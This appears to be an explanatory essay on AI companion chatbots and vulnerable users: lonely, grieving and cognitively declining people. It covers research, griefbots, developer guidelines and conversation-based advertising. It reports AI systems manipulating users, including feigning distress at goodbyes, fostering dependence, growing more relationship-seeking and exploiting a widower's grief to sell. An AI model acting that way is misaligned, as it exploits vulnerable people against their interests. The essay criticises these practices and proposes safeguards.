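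*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Those who stayed heavily engaged with their companions spent less time with people in person and reported lower well-being. The indirect associations were tiny, around 0.02 on a standardised scale, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers measured chatbot use and human contact in that same survey, so they can't tell whether using companions reduces human contact or whether people with less human contact turn to companions.

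These results conflict less than they seem to. A chat can improve someone's mood that evening without making her any less lonely two weeks later. The benefit also depends on what the chat replaces. Chatting helps more than watching videos, about as much as keeping a journal over two weeks, and less than talking to a person.

Researchers know least about the people who would otherwise have no one to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled eight trials with 611 participants and found a small fall in depression (0.25 standard deviations). Their estimate for loneliness is too imprecise to be useful, ranging from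 an enormous benefit to serious harm. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and most of the eight tested robots or memory training, not current chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human contacts, but that the more dependent users were lonelier. This was a single survey, so it can't establish causation.

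### When is it right to encourage someone to keep chatting?

The lonely woman's continued use of the chatbot is poor evidence that it is doing her good. In the first session of the steering-vector trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, their distress at parting from the AI grew. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers, which falls far short of a diagnosis of addiction.

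Encouraging a user to continue a conversation can still be good for them. A chatbot should ask a suicidal user to stay in the conversation while she waits for a friend to arrive. It can urge a man to finish the breathing exercise his therapist set, or to practise a phone call once more before he makes it. In each case, the chatbot could explain what the extra time is for, and the encouragement ends when that purpose is met. Asking a user to "stay a little longer" or rewarding them for chatting thirty days in a row has no such stopping point.

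De Freitas would keep the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and empathy, and remove those that exploit their wish to care for others, such as pretending to be upset when a user says goodbye. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible to the second kind because they have fewer others to look after. The distinction is useful, but it may overrate the comforting features. In the steering-vector trial, people became most attached to moderately warm versions of the chatbot, which had no detectable benefit for their health.

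Warmth also appeals most to some of the people it may put at risk. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two versions of a conversation about a pupil whose classmates had ignored his ideas. In one, the chatbot promised always to be there; in the other, it was kind but explained that AI has no feelings. Adolescents felt closer to the first chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5), and those who preferred it had more stress and weaker relationships with family and friends. The researchers conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, but the average ratings for helpfulness, 4.29 and 3.88, differ by more than the ratings for trust, so explaining that AI has no feelings may make a chatbot seem less helpful. Participants only read the conversations, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through a month of use.

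With the woman who prefers her chatbot to her cousin, the chatbot could reasonably ask once what she wants her evenings to be like in six months, and return to the subject if she does or if she mentions cancelling plans to chat with it. It should never speak badly of the people she knows, and when she says goodnight, it should let the conversation end.

### Grief and chatbots that imitate the dead

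A 40-year-old woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that she keeps picking up the phone to call her mother, who died in the spring. A supportive chatbot would tell her that many people do this and ask what she would have told her mother today, without hurrying her towards a list of coping strategies. It would be exploiting her grief if it said that her mother would have wanted her to treat herself, and linked to a spa.

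Then she pastes in some old text messages and asks the chatbot to answer as her mother, just once.

People have been making chatbots that imitate the dead for a decade. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, built an early one from the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. The San Francisco Chronicle later described how Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used a site called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée in 2020. Since the 1990s, many grief researchers have regarded a continuing bond with the dead as a normal part of mourning, no longer assuming that mourners must let go. Some therapists ask clients to speak to an empty chair as if the dead person were sitting in it. There is little direct evidence on how the chatbots affect mourners. For a 2023 study, Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used them. Most had found them helpful, but people whom a chatbot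 had upset might have been less likely to volunteer.

How a company charges for an imitation of a dead person affects how the imitation ends. Project December has charged about ten dollars for a limited conversation. Barbeau rationed his conversation because the simulation would end when its credit ran out. A subscription avoids that abrupt ending, but the company earns money only while the mourner keeps paying, and cancelling can feel like abandoning the dead person. Many businesses try to keep departing subscribers with a discount or a plea. If this company made the plea in the mother's voice, it would be a very clear case of exploitation.

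Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge examine chatbots that simulate the dead in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). They distinguish three parties whose interests can differ: the person whose data the company uses, whoever holds those data after the death, and whoever talks to the simulation. They describe three invented services. In the first, a woman simulates her grandmother, and when the free premium trial ends, the simulation starts recommending a food delivery service. In the second, a dying mother leaves a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son, and it begins to talk as if he would soon see her in person. In the third, an old man secretly buys a twenty-year subscription so that a simulation of him can keep in touch with his adult children. One of them doesn't want the messages but can't stop them, because the contract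 was their father's.

The paper bases four main proposals on these cases. Companies should have a dignified procedure for retiring a simulation, perhaps a digital funeral. They should consistently tell users they are talking to an AI, allow only adults to use these services, and get consent from both the person who will die and the person who will receive the messages. The last proposal seems the strongest, because twenty years of messages can hurt the father's children, while a cancellation can't hurt him. An eight-year-old can't easily tell a recording from a continuing presence, which supports the age limit even though some dying parents will find it cruel. Those parents can leave letters or videos, which will never invent anything.

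The proposals do not directly address price. Charging a fixed fee for a period agreed at the start would remove the company's reason to prolong someone's mourning. Cancelling should take one step, and the simulated relative should not comment on it.

A general chatbot could reasonably agree to the woman's request. She is an adult, she knows what she is asking for, and the chatbot has nothing to sell her. It should tell her beforehand that the words will be its own guess, and afterwards it should return to its ordinary voice and ask her how it was. It should also stop if she starts asking her "mother" for advice, such as whether to sell the house, because the chatbot's answer would carry her mother's authority without being her mother's view.

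### Cognitive decline

A chatbot could support the 71-year-old woman who keeps reordering a food supplement by reminding her, without commenting on her memory, "You ordered this on Monday, and that pack lasts two months. Would you like another?" It would exploit her if it instead offered a monthly delivery "so you never have to remember". Automatic delivery might help with something she takes every day, so the reminder about Monday's order has to come first.

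Suppose she agrees to buy another for the fourth time that month. She may be confused, or she may be buying for her sister or stocking up before a price rise. The chatbot can't check what she already has at home.

With a technique called teach-back, doctors ask patients to explain the plan in their own words, because most people say yes when asked whether they have understood. A shop's chatbot can likewise ask a customer to explain a price, and go over it again more simply if the answer is wrong.

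A shop shouldn't assess anyone's mental capacity, but it could borrow principles from the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales. The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. Capacity also depends on the decision, so someone may be able to choose her lunch but not remortgage her house. To make a decision, she must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Retaining it for a short time can be enough, so a woman who will forget the purchase tomorrow may still be making a valid choice.

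Mistakes with money can appear early in dementia. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2021), Nicholas, Langa and colleagues studied more than 80,000 older Americans who lived alone. Those later diagnosed with dementia were more likely than the others to miss payments as much as six years before diagnosis. But the difference was small (7.7% versus 7.3%), so a missed payment is very weak evidence of dementia in any one person.

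How far the assistant should intervene therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the customer could undo it. For a 20-dollar supplement that she can return, a reminder is enough. A generous returns policy would protect her further without anyone having to judge her mental capacity. If she were sending her savings to a stranger, a delay and a conversation with a person would be reasonable.

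Some people would want a relative to know if a chatbot noticed that they were struggling. American stockbrokers must make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account. The firm can call the contact if it is worried, but the contact gains no power over the account. If the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer of 65 or over, it may also delay a payment for 15 business days, and sometimes longer. The arrangement works because the customer picks the contact while she is well. A chatbot that found a daughter's name in old messages and wrote to her would disclose a guess about the mother's health to someone the mother had not chosen. It can instead ask the mother whether she would like to send a copy of her order to anyone.

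A shop that refuses a capable woman's order because she repeated herself humiliates her, and she may stop asking questions for fear of sounding confused. Many people with early dementia manage most of their affairs for years. If the customer has been told about Monday's order, can say what she is paying and still wants the supplement, the assistant should sell it to her.

### What developers tell their models

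OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic published the current version of the constitution in January 2026.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on respecting users' real-world ties. Under this section, its models should support users' relationships with others and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Businesses that build products on the models can't switch it off. OpenAI also forbids its models from steering users towards their own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts.

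Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, and when it gives emotional support, it should show that it cares about them having other sources of support. Anthropic suggests treating influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, which is close to the disclosure test. It lets a business like the shop restrict Claude or give it a sales job, but not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions.

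Under either document, the assistant that pressed the widower would be misbehaving. The harder question is whether the models comply.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 97% of its difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and used automated grading. The steering-vector study also included ratings of how strongly 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 sought a relationship with the user. On a ten-point scale, the ratings rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's AI at a setting of 0.28, and attachment peaked at a setting near 0.5. Another language model did the rating, and most of the models predate the current rules. The trend therefore can't show that the rules have failed,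 but it does show that models were becoming more relationship-seeking while developers were writing the rules.

Anthropic has also published unflattering measurements, in the study of how Claude conversations can disempower users. Neither company has published the test that matters most here, which is whether a model given a sales job treats a grieving customer differently from an otherwise similar customer who is not grieving.

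### Advertising based on conversations

A chatbot can follow every one of these rules while the company around it uses the conversation to sell. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising since December 2025, though it left out the EU, Britain and South Korea at the start. Both companies set limits when they launched:

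| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the conversation affects | A labelled advertisement below the answer | Advertisements and recommended posts across Meta's apps |
| Excluded topics | Sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics | Religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership |
| What users can do | Turn off personalisation, pay for a plan without advertisements, or accept fewer free messages | Adjust their advertising preferences, or avoid Meta AI |

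OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would not show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are minors. Minors who don't say they are under 18 are therefore covered only if the prediction is right, and it has reportedly mistaken some minors for adults.

Meta's excluded topics closely follow the special categories in European data protection law and, like them, omit bereavement, debt and loneliness. OpenAI's list is open-ended, and loneliness might count as mental health. But if a man asks how to cook for one because his wife has died, his question is about cooking, so the exclusion may not apply. An advertisement for meal kits might be what he needs, while one for an expensive "legacy" portrait of his wife might succeed by exploiting his grief. A system that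 selects advertisements by clicks cannot distinguish between these cases.

Separating answers from advertisements prevents the worst thing the shop's assistant did, which was to use the trust built in conversation to make the sale. But a company could still time its advertisements to a user's grief. Outsiders could check for this with the removal test, by asking the same cooking question with and without mentioning a bereavement and comparing the advertisements.

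Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. That removes one motive for exploiting a conversation, but a company that sells subscriptions also gains when people find it hard to leave.

### A reply to the widower

Suppose delivery from the widower's shop normally costs 8 dollars and is free for members. A defensible reply to his first question about the plan would be:

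"I'm sorry about your wife. The plan costs 40 dollars a month, or 480 dollars a year. Each delivery costs 8 dollars without it, so the plan saves you money only if you order more than five times a month. How often do you think you'll order? You can also shop without the plan and join later at the same price."

The condolence is one sentence because he mentioned a death and most people would find silence cold. It leaves out his evenings and what his wife would have wanted, since neither is relevant to whether he orders six times a month. The yearly price and the break-even point give him facts to weigh, and the question about his orders leaves the judgement to him. The last sentence removes any sense of urgency, but the shop may include it only if it is true.

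The reply also doesn't mention that members can chat with the assistant at any hour, because that is the one feature whose appeal depends on his grief, and he loses little if he has to ask about it. Mentioning it once, openly, might still be fair, since some widowers would be glad to know. If he asks for company, the assistant can tell him about the feature and add that a local bereavement group is free.

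A few minutes later, he repeats his question. The assistant answers: "It's 480 dollars a year, and it pays off above five orders a month. Before you decide, could you tell me what you'd be paying and what you'd use it for?" It doesn't point out that he has asked before, because that would embarrass him if he had forgotten and annoy him if the first answer was unclear. The shorter answer is suitable in either case. The shop keeps no note about his memory, because a single repeated question doesn't justify it.

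If he replies that the plan costs 480 dollars and that he'll order groceries twice a week, the assistant should sign him up. He understands the price, eight or nine orders a month would save him about 30 dollars, and his grief is no reason to refuse him. The shop should then email him the price and a cancellation link, and email him again before the plan renews, as it should for every customer. If he says the plan costs 40 dollars a year, the assistant should correct him once. If he repeats the mistake, it should offer to email him the details so that he can join from the email another day. He may find that irritating, but he can still order his groceries.
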